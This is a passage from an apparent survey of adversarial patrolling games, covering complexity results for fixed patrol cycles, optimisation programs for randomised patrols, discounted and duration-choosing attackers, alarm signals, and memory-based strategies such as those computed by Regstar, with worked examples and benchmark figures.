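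On a line of targets, going back and forth between the two ends works whenever any fixed route does. Any patroller that has to visit both ends must sometimes travel from a given target to the farther end and back, and this route never leaves the target alone for longer than that. The designer only has to check that each target's penetration time is at least twice its distance to the farther end. With targets at 0, 4 and 10 steps along a corridor, the penetration times must be at least 20, 12 and 20 steps.

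On general maps, Basilico and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by relating it to the Hamiltonian circuit problem, which asks whether a network has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. They make every place in a network of n places a target with a penetration time of n steps. The patroller must then visit all n targets in every n steps, and because it makes only n visits in that time, it must visit each target exactly once. A method that finds suitable patrols would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian circuit problem, which is NP-complete and therefore NP-hard.

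### Why the shortest cycle can be extremely long

Basilico and colleagues also concluded that the patrol problem is in NP. They argued that if any fixed cycle works, one exists that is no longer than the longest penetration time, and a computer can quickly check a cycle of that length.

*The Cyclic-Routing UAV Problem is PSPACE-Complete* (Ho and Ouaknine, 2014) shows that this argument fails by giving a map with four targets on which the shortest cycle has 11 visits, above the claimed limit of 10.

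A one-way tour of a building shows how this can happen. From the entrance, the patroller walks through room A1 or A2 to a hall, then through room B1, B2 or B3 back to the entrance. A round takes four steps. An attack takes eight steps in an A room and 12 in a B room. The patroller must therefore alternate between the A rooms and take the B rooms in a fixed rotation:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
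|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A room | A1 | A2 | A1 | A2 | A1 | A2 |
| B room | B1 | B2 | B3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |

The pattern repeats only after six rounds, or 24 steps, which is twice the longest penetration time.

Ho and Ouaknine use the same idea with a chain of junctions whose numbers of branches are successive primes (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). The patroller must rotate through the branches at every junction, so the number of rounds in a cycle is the product of the primes. Ten junctions have 129 branches in total, and the shortest cycle has about 6.5 billion rounds. The cycle length grows faster than any fixed power of the map's size, so checking a cycle visit by visit can take more than polynomial time.

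The problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers think it is larger. The proof encodes a logic puzzle that continues from one round to the next. The direction the patroller walks through a part of the map stands for "true" or "false", and tight deadlines force the patroller to carry these choices over into the next round. The result holds even for one patroller and travel times that are the same in both directions.

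### Searching for a fixed cycle

Basilico and colleagues' search program builds a route one target at a time and backtracks when a deadline can no longer be met. It also backtracks when the route has visited every target and returned to its start but would miss a deadline if repeated. This second rule keeps the search finite, but it can discard the beginning of a valid longer cycle. On the one-way tour, a route that starts in A1 has visited every target when it returns to A1 after four rounds. Repeating those four rounds would leave B2 unvisited for 16 steps, so the program rejects them and never reaches the sixth round. It also fails from every other starting room. A reported failure therefore doesn't prove that no fixed cycle exists.

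In tests on 1,000 random maps with 500 targets each, the best version of the program, which always tries the least-visited target first, found a cycle or reported failure within ten minutes on 90.2% of the maps. These runs took 5.5 seconds on average. A version that chose the next target at random finished on only 9.8% of the maps.

Most of these maps were probably easy to solve. Let L be the longest of the shortest travel times between two targets. Visiting all 500 targets in any order takes at most 500L steps, but the penetration times were drawn at random from a range that went up to 500,000L. The chance that a given target needs a visit more often than every 500L steps is about one in 1,000. About 61% of the maps have no such target, so any order works on them.

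A program can solve a small map exactly by tracking the patroller's position and the time since its last visit to each target. There are finitely many such states, and a fixed patrol exists exactly when the patroller can move through them forever without missing a deadline. The 29-place example has at most 1.35 million states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of targets, so this method is infeasible for 500 targets.

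*Patrolling cop vs omniscient robber* (Chiarelli, Dorbec and colleagues, 2026) also studies fixed patrols, but in a different game, where the robber is already on the map, knows the cop's whole route and keeps moving to avoid the cop. The cop wins by coming within a certain distance of the robber, and the aim is to find the smallest distance that is enough for the cop to win. The paper gives an exact formula for trees, which are maps without loops. For example, if three corridors of four steps each meet at a junction, the cop must be able to catch the robber from two steps away. For large n-by-n grids, the smallest distance is between about 3n/8 and n/2.

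These results do not apply to attackers who must stay in one place. On a ring, a cop who must land exactly on the robber's position never succeeds, because the robber always has a free place to move to. But a patroller circling the same ring catches every attacker whose attack takes as long as a full circuit.

### The program for the best random patrol

If no fixed cycle works, the patroller has to randomise. Basilico and colleagues mostly consider memoryless patrols, in which the next move depends only on the patroller's current position and not on the direction it is facing. The map can't be reduced to its targets here, because if the patroller chose only which target to visit next, an attacker who saw it enter a long corridor would know that it couldn't turn back.

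Let αᵢⱼ be the probability that a patroller at place i moves to place j. Let mₜ(i, w) be the probability that a patroller at i does not enter target t during the next w steps. With no steps left, this probability is 1. Otherwise it is

mₜ(i, w) = Σ αᵢⱼ mₜ(j, w − 1),

where the sum covers every place j except t. This is the backward calculation used for perimeters, written for misses instead of detections. (Basilico and colleagues calculate the same probabilities forwards.)

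Suppose an attacker gains vₜ by getting through at target t and loses ε if caught. If target t has penetration time dₜ and the attack starts when the patroller is at i, the attacker's expected payoff is

vₜ mₜ(i, dₜ) − ε(1 − mₜ(i, dₜ)).

The program minimizes a number u by choosing move probabilities that keep this payoff at or below u for every target and every patroller position. The probabilities of leaving each place must add up to 1, and any move that no passage allows has probability zero. If every target is worth 1 and there is no penalty, u is the attacker's best chance of success, so the guarantee is 1 − u.

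The program is hard to solve because the formula for mₜ multiplies the α's by the m's, and both are unknown during the search for a patrol. These products make the problem non-convex, so the average of two good solutions may be a bad one.

On a map of three rooms with a door between each pair, where an attack takes three steps, a patroller who always goes clockwise catches every attacker, and so does one who always goes anticlockwise. If the program averages the two sets of move probabilities, the patroller chooses each direction with probability 1/2 at every step. An attacker who enters a room as the patroller leaves it then escapes detection with probability 1/4. If the patroller goes clockwise with probability p at each step, it catches any attacker with probability at least 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/2. A solver that starts at p = 1/2 and follows the slope stays there, because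 the slope is zero.

The same three rooms are a counterexample to a theorem in the 2009 framework, which states that if every place is connected to every other, the patroller loses nothing by choosing each place without regard to its current position. A patroller that picks one of the three rooms independently at every step can guarantee a detection probability of at most 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70, while one that follows the fixed circuit guarantees 1.

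### When the two sides value targets differently

If the patroller and the attacker value the targets differently, minimising the attacker's payoff may not be best for the patroller. Basilico and colleagues handle this case in two stages. They first look for a patrol that makes every attack unprofitable, so that the attacker stays away. If they find none, they solve a separate program for each possible attack. Each program considers only the patrols that make its attack the attacker's best choice, and finds the one that is best for the patroller. The patroller then uses the best of these patrols.

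Removing attacks that the attacker never needs reduces the number of programs. If the patroller can only get from place X to the target in time by passing through place Y, attacking while the patroller is at X is at least as good for the attacker as attacking while the patroller is at Y.

They also remove places that are not on any shortest path between two targets, on the grounds that a patroller gains nothing by going there, but a memoryless patroller sometimes does. Suppose two corridors connect targets A and B, one two steps long and the other three, and an attack takes five steps. A patroller that goes out by one corridor and back by the other catches every attacker. If the program removes the longer corridor, a memoryless patroller in the middle of the shorter one cannot tell which target it has just left, and the best detection probability it can guarantee is 3/4. The earlier search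 for a fixed cycle would find the back-and-forth route in this case, but the removal rule still needs a better justification for random patrols.

The computing times show how much the reductions help. The last column is for games in which a single program is enough:

| Map | All attacks | After removals | Single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, 29 places | over 48 h | 29 min | 48 s |
| Ring, 15 places | 3 h 38 min | 12 min | 49 s |
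| Tree, 16 places | 35 h 11 min | 27 min | 1 min 3 s |
| Figure of eight, 13 places | 6 h 9 min | 27 min | 6 s |
| Figure of eight, 20 places | 46 h 52 min | 1 h 53 min | 4 min 45 s |

The first column makes the improvement look larger than it is. It counts 812 programs for the main example, but five targets and 29 places give only 145 attacks, and 30 remained after the removals. Like the numerical searches for fences, the solver, SNOPT, may stop at a patrol that is only locally best.

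### When a single program is enough

A game is strictly competitive if whatever is better for one side is worse for the other. Basilico and colleagues apply the single program that minimises u whenever both sides rank the targets in the same order. If the resulting u is negative, the attacker stays away.

When outcomes are uncertain, the program can choose the worse patrol for the patroller even if both players rank the targets in the same order. Suppose targets A and B are worth 10 and 11 to the attacker, but 1 and 100 to the patroller, and there is no penalty for being caught. One patrol misses half of all attacks on either target. A second misses 90% of attacks on A and 60% of those on B. Against the first, the attacker expects 5 from A and 5.5 from B, so he attacks B and the patroller loses 50 on average. Against the second, he expects 9 from A and 6.6 from B, so he attacks A and the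 patroller loses only 0.9 on average. The program would choose the first patrol because the attacker's expected payoff is lower.

The single program is safe if the attacker's value plus the penalty for capture is the same multiple of the patroller's value at every target. The two sides then have exactly opposite preferences, even between a likely small loss and an unlikely large one. A designer who only wants the largest guarantee can always use the program by setting all values to 1 and the penalty to 0.

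### Attackers who prefer not to wait

In the programs so far, the attacker waits as long as necessary for the best moment. *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games*, by Vorobeychik, An and colleagues, gives the attacker a reason to hurry by multiplying the payoff by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. In most of their tests, γ is 0.95.

They illustrate the difference with a coast guard boat in New York harbour and an attack that takes one step. A patient attacker waits until the boat has gone to one of the two most valuable targets, then always succeeds. No patrol can prevent this, so in the model, staying at the base for ever is as good as any other patrol. If waiting one step halves the payoff, the boat can halve the attacker's expected payoff by going to each of the two targets with probability 1/2.

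In the zero-sum program, V(i) is the attacker's expected payoff when the patroller is at place i. It must be at least the payoff from any attack started now, and at least the value of waiting, which is γ times the average of V at the patroller's next place. The program minimises the sum of the V(i). It is also non-convex, because it multiplies unknown move probabilities by unknown payoffs.

Even so, it solved maps with 1,000 targets in under 200 seconds. These large tests appear to have used one-step attacks, which make the problem much easier because the chance that an attack succeeds depends only on the patroller's next move. If V is known at the neighbouring places, finding the best move probabilities at one place is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The designer can start with a guess for V, improve it place by place and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by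 at most γ, so with γ = 0.95 about 90 rounds make it 100 times smaller.

With longer attacks, the patroller's later moves matter as well as the next one. The same move probabilities also have to protect other targets at other times, so the designer can't choose them separately for each place. For three-step attacks on only ten targets, the average computing time was 0.3 seconds for memoryless patrols and 1,325 seconds for patrols that remember three moves.

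Vorobeychik and colleagues also compared their program with Basilico and colleagues' on random maps, with one-step attacks and no discounting. The patrols from Vorobeychik and colleagues' program gave the attacker a lower payoff, especially on maps with few targets. This may be partly because the older program is constrained to protect against attacks launched when the patroller is at any place on the map, including places a good patrol would never visit.

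If the players' payoffs are not exactly opposite, the computation takes much longer. The exact program needed nearly 300 seconds for nine targets. An approximation that restricts each move probability to a limited set of values took under two seconds, but 50 targets was close to the most it could handle. Allowing ten values between 0 and 1 gave nearly the same result as allowing 50 values.

Adding robots makes all these programs larger. Three robots on a map of 29 places can occupy 24,389 combinations of positions, and an attacker who sees the robots can wait for any one of them before attacking.

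### Dynamic programming

Improving V place by place is an example of dynamic programming, which breaks a long decision problem into single steps. Dynamic programming works for zero-sum games but can fail in other leader-follower games. If the leader changes a later move, the follower may act differently much earlier, so the leader can't settle the last moves first.

*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by tracking every way the follower might have responded so far. For each partial plan of the leader, the method stores the situations these responses could have produced and discards those that are no better for either player than another with the same outlook.

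One of the tests is a patrolling problem from earlier work by Vorobeychik and Satinder Singh. For a six-step game, the new method took 4 seconds when the patroller's moves could depend only on the current state, and 66 seconds when they could depend on everything the patroller had seen and done. Two older methods based on linear and mixed-integer programs exceeded the ten-minute time limit once the game had two steps.

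However, this patrolling test does not show that the new method is needed, because ordinary dynamic programming found a solution with the same value in 0.14 seconds. Six steps is also short for a patrol that never ends. Dibangoye and colleagues' general bound requires 104 steps to keep the error below 0.1 if the discount factor is 0.95 and the payoff per step is at most 1.

They also prove that finding the leader's best plan is NP-hard if the plan must be memoryless and may not use chance. This result applies to leader-follower games in general and does not establish whether the best random patrol is equally hard to find.

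### Alarms that don't give the exact location

Many sites have sensors that detect an intrusion but cannot locate it exactly. Nicola Basilico, Giuseppe De Nittis and Nicola Gatti studied this case in *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2017). When the alarm sounds, the patroller knows that one of several targets is under attack and must choose a route that reaches as many of them as possible in time.

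In the lobby with three rooms, suppose an attack takes three steps in every room. Without an alarm, an attacker who waits until the patroller is in a room gets caught with probability at most 1/3, since the patroller can enter only one room in the next three steps. With an alarm that always sounds but doesn't identify the room, the patroller can wait in the lobby and then check two rooms chosen at random, which raises the guaranteed probability to 2/3. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti prove that waiting in one well-chosen place is always the best patrol if the alarm never misses an attack and never gives a false signal.

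The hard part is choosing the patroller's response. This takes polynomial time on lines and cycles, where the places the patroller has already checked always form one unbroken stretch. On trees the problem is NP-hard, because the patroller has to decide which branches to enter before time runs out, much like choosing what to pack in a bag of limited size. On general graphs, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best result on every map, even if the game is zero-sum.

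Trees are therefore hard for patrollers with this kind of alarm, but this does not settle how hard they are without one.

### Attackers who choose how long to stay

*Patrol Scheduling Against Adversaries with Varying Attack Durations* (Yang, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) studies a zero-sum game in which the attacker gains more the longer an attack lasts, like a thief emptying a warehouse. The attacker chooses the target, start time and duration, collects a certain amount per step, and incurs a penalty M if the patroller arrives before the attack ends. Finding the best memoryless patrol is again a non-convex problem in general.

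The problem becomes simpler if there is no penalty and each target yields a constant amount per step. The attacker then has no reason to leave before the patroller comes. If the attacker can see the patroller at all times, the patroller has to minimise the longest expected time to reach any target from any position, with each time weighted by the target's yield. Yang and colleagues know of no general method for this.

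If the attacker can only see the patroller leave the chosen target, the attacker's expected gain depends on the expected time until the patroller returns. When all moves take one step, a patroller that spends a share s of its time at a target returns after 1/s steps on average. It should therefore divide its time in proportion to what the targets yield per step. For three rooms that yield 3, 2 and 1 per step, the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the attacker expects to gain 6 from attacking any room.

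For an attacker who cannot see the patroller, Yang and colleagues express the result with the Kemeny constant, the expected time to reach a random place when places are weighted by the share of time the patroller spends there. It is the same from every starting point. They conclude that the attacker should always choose the target with the highest yield and can expect a payoff of the Kemeny constant times that yield. This formula is right only when every place takes equally long to reach on average, as on a ring that the patroller circles. Otherwise, the time to reach a particular target can be quite different from the Kemeny constant. If the patroller in the lobby example chooses all three rooms equally often, the constant is 3.5 steps, but an attacker in one of the rooms has an average of 5.5 steps before the patroller arrives.

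Without a penalty, a fixed circuit can be a good patrol. On a ring of five equally valuable places, the patroller returns to each place every five steps, and no patrol can have a shorter average return time at all five. With a penalty, random timing becomes useful, because on a fixed circuit the attacker can collect four steps' worth of value and leave safely just before the patroller returns.

Yang and colleagues therefore look for a compromise between short return times and unpredictability. One of their methods follows a short round trip but skips each stop with a fixed probability. Another moves at random, guided by how much an attacker could have taken from each place since the last visit. In simulations where the amount taken per step grew with time and the penalty was 600, an attacker who could see the patroller had an expected payoff of 0.46 against this second method, compared with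 344 against a patrol that minimised the Kemeny constant. Yang and colleagues don't prove that these patrols are optimal. A search through all combinations of position and accumulated gains finds the best patrol that doesn't use chance, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of places.

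## Using memory to improve the guarantee

FindP computes the best memoryless perimeter patrol, but a patrol that remembers earlier moves might do better. In 2011, Agmon and colleagues left open whether memoryless patrols are optimal, writing that this would be hard to prove or disprove. A short argument answers the question for the ring example.

### What one remembered move is worth

The comparison of movement models showed that omnidirectional robots can raise their guarantee in the ring example from 11/27 to 1/2 by remembering the direction of their last step. Memoryless patrols are therefore not optimal for them. On the larger ring in that comparison, with 16 empty segments between robots, remembering the last direction makes the guarantee more than ten times as high.

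The mixed attack that limited the random choice of three routes to 2/3 also limits what more memory could add. The attacker strikes at once, choosing segments 2 and 5 with probability 1/3 each and segments 3 and 4 with probability 1/6 each. The robots' eight possible walks (C for clockwise, A for anticlockwise) catch this attacker with the following probabilities:

| Walk | Segments visited | Probability of a catch |
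|---|---|---|
| CCC | 2, 3, 4 | 2/3 |
| AAA | 3, 4, 5 | 2/3 |
| CAA or ACC | 2, 5 | 2/3 |
| CCA | 2, 3 | 1/2 |
| AAC | 4, 5 | 1/2 |
| CAC | 2 | 1/3 |
| ACA | 5 | 1/3 |

However much the robots remember, their next three moves are one of these walks, so no patrol can guarantee more than 2/3.

The true limit is lower, because the attacker can also wait. After every move, the attacker can work out the probability that the next move will be in the same direction. Let s be the highest value that this probability ever takes. The attacker waits until it equals s, and then enters segment 4 or 5 (if the last move was anticlockwise, the segments are mirrored). The robots visit segment 5 if they start with A or go CAA, and segment 4 if they start with AA or go CCC. The two detection probabilities therefore add up to

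P(first move A) + P(first two moves AA) + P(first move C, then two equal moves).

The first term is 1 − s. In each of the other two terms, a later move has to repeat the one before it, which happens with probability at most s. The second term is therefore at most (1 − s)s and the third at most s × s. The total is at most 1 − s + (1 − s)s + s² = 1, so at least one of the two segments has a detection probability of 1/2 or less. (If the probability only approaches s without reaching it, the attacker can get as close to this result as they like.)

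Robots that stay in formation and move at every step therefore cannot guarantee more than 1/2, however much they remember. Remembering one move is enough to guarantee 1/2.

The same idea applies to directional robots that need a step to turn. An attacker can wait until the robots' probability of going straight on is at its highest, s, and then enter segment 5, just behind a robot. To catch the attacker, the robots must turn at once and then go straight, which has probability at most (1 − s)s. That is never more than 1/4, which the memoryless patrol with p = 1/2 guarantees. In the earlier case with fifteen empty segments and an eight-step attack, the limit is (1 − s)s⁷, which is largest at s = 7/8, and the best memoryless patrol achieves this maximum. In these cases, remembering more than the heading does not improve the guarantee. For longer attacks on larger rings, robots can reach the weakest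 segment in more ways, and this argument is not enough to determine whether memory helps.

### An optimal strategy always exists

Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues (2015) proved in *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* that an optimal strategy exists on any map if the patroller may use everything it has done so far. This was not obvious, because longer and longer memories might have kept improving the guarantee without ever reaching its limit.

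The proof starts with a sequence of strategies whose guarantees approach the best possible value. The next step is to take a subsequence whose move probabilities converge after every possible history. The limits define a new strategy. If its guarantee fell short of the best value, some attack would succeed too often against it within a finite time. But over any finite time the new strategy is almost identical to strategies far along the subsequence, so the same attack would also succeed too often against them, contradicting their guarantees.

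Brázdil and colleagues show that in some games, remembering a fixed number of recent moves is not enough for an optimal strategy, however large the number, contrary to a claim by Basilico and colleagues. Two small examples show what kind of memory is useful. In both, the patroller can stay where it is or move to any other place in one step. Unlike in the ring example, the attacker may also strike at the patroller's current place, and the patroller must then visit it again in time.

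The first example has three places, and an attack on any of them takes two steps. A patroller that picks each place with probability 1/3 at every step guarantees a detection probability of 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 0.556. The optimal patroller uses a clock to choose between places 1 and 3 at even steps and between places 2 and 3 at odd steps. It picks place 3 with probability 1 − g and the other place with probability g.

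Every two-step attack on place 1 or place 2 includes exactly one step at which that place is available, so the patroller detects it with probability g. The patroller misses place 3 on both steps with probability g², so an attack there is detected with probability 1 − g². These detection probabilities are equal when g = (√5 − 1)/2, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which gives a guarantee of about 0.618.

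The second example has five places. An attack takes two steps at two of them and three steps at the other three. Choosing among all five uniformly at random at each step guarantees only 9/25. The optimal patroller keeps two rotations, one through the pair and one through the other three places. Both rotations advance at every step, and the patroller tosses a fair coin each time to decide which one to follow. During any attack, the attacked place comes up exactly once in its rotation, and the patroller follows that rotation with probability 1/2, so the guarantee is 1/2.

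### Why remembering recent moves isn't enough

Brázdil and colleagues prove that 1/2 is the best possible by counting visits. If the guarantee is v, the patroller must visit a place with attack length k at least v times on average in every k steps, or v/k times per step. It can only make one visit per step, so if every place is a target, v cannot exceed

1 / (sum of 1/k over all places).

For the five places, the sum is 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, which gives 1/2. For the three places, the bound is 2/3, above the true value of 0.618.

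To reach this bound, the patroller must not visit a place twice within its attack length, so an optimal patroller must eventually follow the two rotations. Now suppose the coin selects the pair many times in a row. The patroller goes back and forth between those two places, and it can no longer tell from its recent moves which place is next in the other rotation. However many recent moves it remembers, a long enough run will eventually occur, and the attacker can wait for it. With a counter that repeatedly runs from 1 to 6, the patroller can keep track of its place however long the run is.

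Kučera and Lamser, in *Regular Strategies and Strategy Improvement*, found a similar case in which all five places are equally hard to attack. After leaving a place, the patroller has two moves to reach any of the other four. Always choosing one of those four at random guarantees 7/16. With suitable memory, the patroller can instead pick one of two places, then one of the remaining two, and then either the place it started from or the one it passed over at first. This guarantees 1/2, and Kučera and Lamser prove that no strategy based on a fixed number of recent places can achieve this.

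### When an optimal strategy is easy to build

Brázdil and colleagues can build an optimal strategy in polynomial time under three conditions:

- every place is a target;
- the patroller can go from any place to any other, or stay put, in one step;
- for each attack length k, the number of places with that attack length is a multiple of k.

Few buildings meet the second condition, but it holds for a guard who watches many doors through cameras on a single screen. Suppose four doors take two steps to break open and six take three. The guard splits the two-step doors into two pairs and the three-step doors into three pairs. Within each kind, the pairs take turns, one per step. At every step the guard tosses a coin to choose the kind, then picks at random one of the two doors in the pair whose turn it is. An attack on any door is detected with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which equals the upper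 bound of 1/(4/2 + 6/3).

The input lists only how many places have each attack length, and the running time depends on the number of digits in this list. The method can therefore handle far more places than a program that needs variables for each place.

The three-place example fails the last condition because three is not a multiple of two. Brázdil and colleagues have a method for such cases. It repeatedly splits off the remainder, much like Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, and balances the parts by solving polynomial equations, which is where the golden ratio comes from. In one case with about 7 × 10¹⁷ places, a computer solved the 30 equations needed in a fraction of a second. The resulting guarantee was 0.052475, compared with an upper bound of 0.052479. They conjecture that the method always gives an optimal strategy when all attack lengths are equal, but for cases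 with a remainder they cite a proof only for two-step attacks.

If some passages are missing, the patroller may still be able to follow the same rotations. Deciding whether it can is NP-complete, even if the first and third conditions hold and every attack takes three steps. If every attack takes two steps, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

For a general map, *Solving Adversarial Patrolling Games with Bounded Error* introduced what it describes as the first algorithm for finding a near-optimal strategy among all those that may use the whole history. Brázdil and colleagues give an algorithm that allows attack lengths to differ between places, but it takes exponential time. They also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come closer than 1/n to the best guarantee on a map with n places. This follows from the same link to the Hamiltonian circuit problem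 as before. If every attack takes n steps, the best guarantee is 1 on a map with such a circuit and at most 1 − 1/n on any other.

### Patrollers with a finite memory

Practical methods give the patroller a fixed number of memory values at each place. A state is a place together with a memory value, and the patroller chooses its next state at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. This is the same as a memoryless patrol on a larger map, where each place appears once for each memory value. A simple example is a robot's heading, which gives two memory values per segment.

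Suppose a corridor has targets A and B at its ends and a junction X in the middle, one step from each. An attack takes four steps. A memoryless patroller at X can only toss a coin to choose the next target, so an attack at either end succeeds half the time. With two memory values at X, one for "go to A next" and one for "go to B next", the patroller can alternate between the targets and catch every attacker.

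*Regstar* proves that strategies of this kind can come as close as desired to the best guarantee of any strategy. The proof starts from an optimal strategy. Two histories count as similar if they end in the same place and offer nearly the same chances of reaching each target in time, so there are only finitely many kinds of history. When the patroller's history becomes similar to an earlier part of it, the patroller forgets everything since then and continues from the earlier point. At most one such jump affects any attack, so the loss is small.

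The proof doesn't give a practical memory size. For the example with five places and two rotations, its method distinguishes up to 5 × 10¹⁵ kinds of history to come within 0.1 of the optimum, although a counter with six values is enough to reach the optimum itself. Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling*, proved that when the damage depends on how long an attack goes undetected, an optimal strategy also exists and finite memory again comes arbitrarily close to it. Both papers leave open whether some finite memory always reaches the optimum.

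### Improving a strategy step by step

Once the memory values are fixed, the designer must choose the probability of every move between states. Gradient methods start with random probabilities and find the attacks that work best against them. They then calculate how a small change in each probability would affect the success of these attacks, adjust all the probabilities slightly to reduce it, and repeat.

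*Automatic Synthesis of Efficient Regular Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2018) reports that adjusting the strategy against only the worst attack works badly, because the change that helps most against that attack may help another that is nearly as bad succeed. The paper's program therefore combines the best changes against all attacks close to the worst, giving more weight to the more successful attacks.

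That program only handles passages that take one step to cross, so it must divide longer ones into many artificial places. *Regstar* removes this restriction and allows for sensors that sometimes miss. It works backwards from each target and merges all routes that start in the same state and take the same time, which avoids listing an exponential number of them. It repeats the search from many random starting points and keeps the best result.

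In the first test, each map had ten targets placed at random on a grid, and both programs improved the same 50 starting strategies. *Regstar* took about 100 to 200 seconds per map, while the 2018 program reached the 1,600-second limit on all the largest grids. When both finished, their patrols were about equally good.

The second test used 18 cash machines in Montreal. The 2018 program would have needed more than 3,000 artificial places for this map, but its limit was about 100. The values of the machines ranged from 180 to 200, so perfect protection would score at most 200. The best score found was 64 without memory and 81 with four memory values per machine. The average time for one run rose from 5 seconds to about 21 minutes.

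Memory made a bigger difference in office buildings, where each floor has ten offices along a corridor. The maximum score is 100. In the first three columns, a visit detects an attacker with probability 0.9 and an attack takes 100 time units per floor. In the last column, sensors are perfect and an attack takes 112 units, the length of the shortest round of all ten offices.

| Memory values per place | One floor | Two floors | Three floors | One floor, 112 units |
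|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 34 |
| 2 | 41 | 37 | 32 | 50 |
| 4 | 47 | 53 | 44 | 100 |
| 6 | 47 | 57 | 55 | 100 |
| 7 | 51 | 58 | 53 | 100 |
| 8 | 52 | 59 | 56 | 100 |

Without memory, a patroller in the corridor can't tell which offices it has just checked. The cash machines, by contrast, are all directly connected to each other, so the patroller can always go straight to one it has neglected. For three floors, the average run took 2 seconds without memory and about 25 minutes with eight memory values per place.

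### Deciding where to put the memory

Giving every place the same number of memory values is wasteful, because most places need only one or two and each extra value slows the search. The right number depends on how long attacks take as well as on the layout. Kůr and colleagues give an example with three targets, each one step from a central place. If every attack takes six steps, the patroller can visit the targets in turn and needs three memory values at the centre. If an attack takes four steps at one target and eight at the others, the patroller should return to the more vulnerable target after each visit to another, which requires four values at the centre and two at that target.

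Their 2025 method starts with one memory value everywhere and runs an existing program to find the best probabilities. To counter each attack that does at least 75% as much damage as the worst one, it then works out which moves in each state should become more likely and which less likely. If these changes differ between attacks, the patroller needs to act differently in that state at different times, so the method gives the state one memory value for each pattern of changes.

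In the corridor with targets A and B, the search ends with the patroller tossing a coin at X to choose between them. Countering an attack on A requires moving to A more often and to B less often, and countering an attack on B requires the opposite. X gets two memory values, one for each of these patterns. A and B keep one value each because the patroller has only one possible move at the ends. The next search can then find the back-and-forth route. The method repeats these steps as long as the patrol improves. If the total number of states would exceed a chosen limit, it keeps the patterns associated with the most damaging attacks.

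Kůr and colleagues tested the method on more than 50 maps, with 200 runs for each setting, a limit of 180 seconds per run and at most 300 states. They compared it with giving every place the same amount of memory and with a simple rule that gives each place as many memory values as it has exits.

On two-floor office buildings, four memory values at every place are enough for a perfect patrol. The exit rule and the new method both found one in time, but no run with equal memory did. On star-shaped maps with one weak target and three others, a perfect patrol needs six values at the centre and three at the weak target. The exit rule provides only four and one, while the new method consistently reached perfect protection. On random terrains with 33 places, extra memory didn't help. The exit rule created so many states that the search found only poor patrols, while the new method kept the memory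 small and did well.

It did worse than the exit rule on a large airport map with 19 halls, where the damage grows for as long as an attack lasts. The researchers think this is because the first search, without memory, converges slowly when the damage has no upper limit. They also tried starting each new search from the previous solution instead of from random probabilities. This gave no significant advantage overall, although it was the only version that found the perfect patrol on the star with four ordinary targets.

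### How far the result is from the best

Gradient methods, too, can get stuck at a strategy that is only locally best, as the office results show. A patroller with seven memory values can do everything that one with six can, yet the best score for three floors fell from 55 with six values to 53 with seven. In the test with 112-unit attacks, only 1.2% of the 500 runs with four memory values found the perfect patrol, and no memory size had a success rate above 12.2%.

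The score of a finished patrol is still reliable, because *Regstar* calculates it for an attacker who can even see the patroller's current memory value. The real protection is at least as good as the score. But as with fences, only an upper bound can show how much the patrol could still improve.

In 2018, Klaška and colleagues also gave an algorithm for computing an upper bound on the best guarantee. It limits how long the attacker may wait before striking. This weakens the attacker, so the best guarantee against this attacker is at least as high as the true best guarantee. As the permitted delay grows, the bound converges to the true value.

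In the ring example, the bound is 2/3 if the attacker must strike at once. It falls to 3/5 if the attacker may wait for one move, as a small linear program shows, and by the earlier argument it approaches 1/2 as the delay grows. On larger maps, the running time grows exponentially with the permitted delay, though the algorithm often finishes quickly on maps with few passages. In the experiments, the gap between the bound and the patrols found was often small.

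Without such a bound, a designer can judge a patrol only on maps where the optimum is already known, such as the office buildings with a perfect round. The Montreal score of 81 comes with no upper bound, so a much better patrol may exist.
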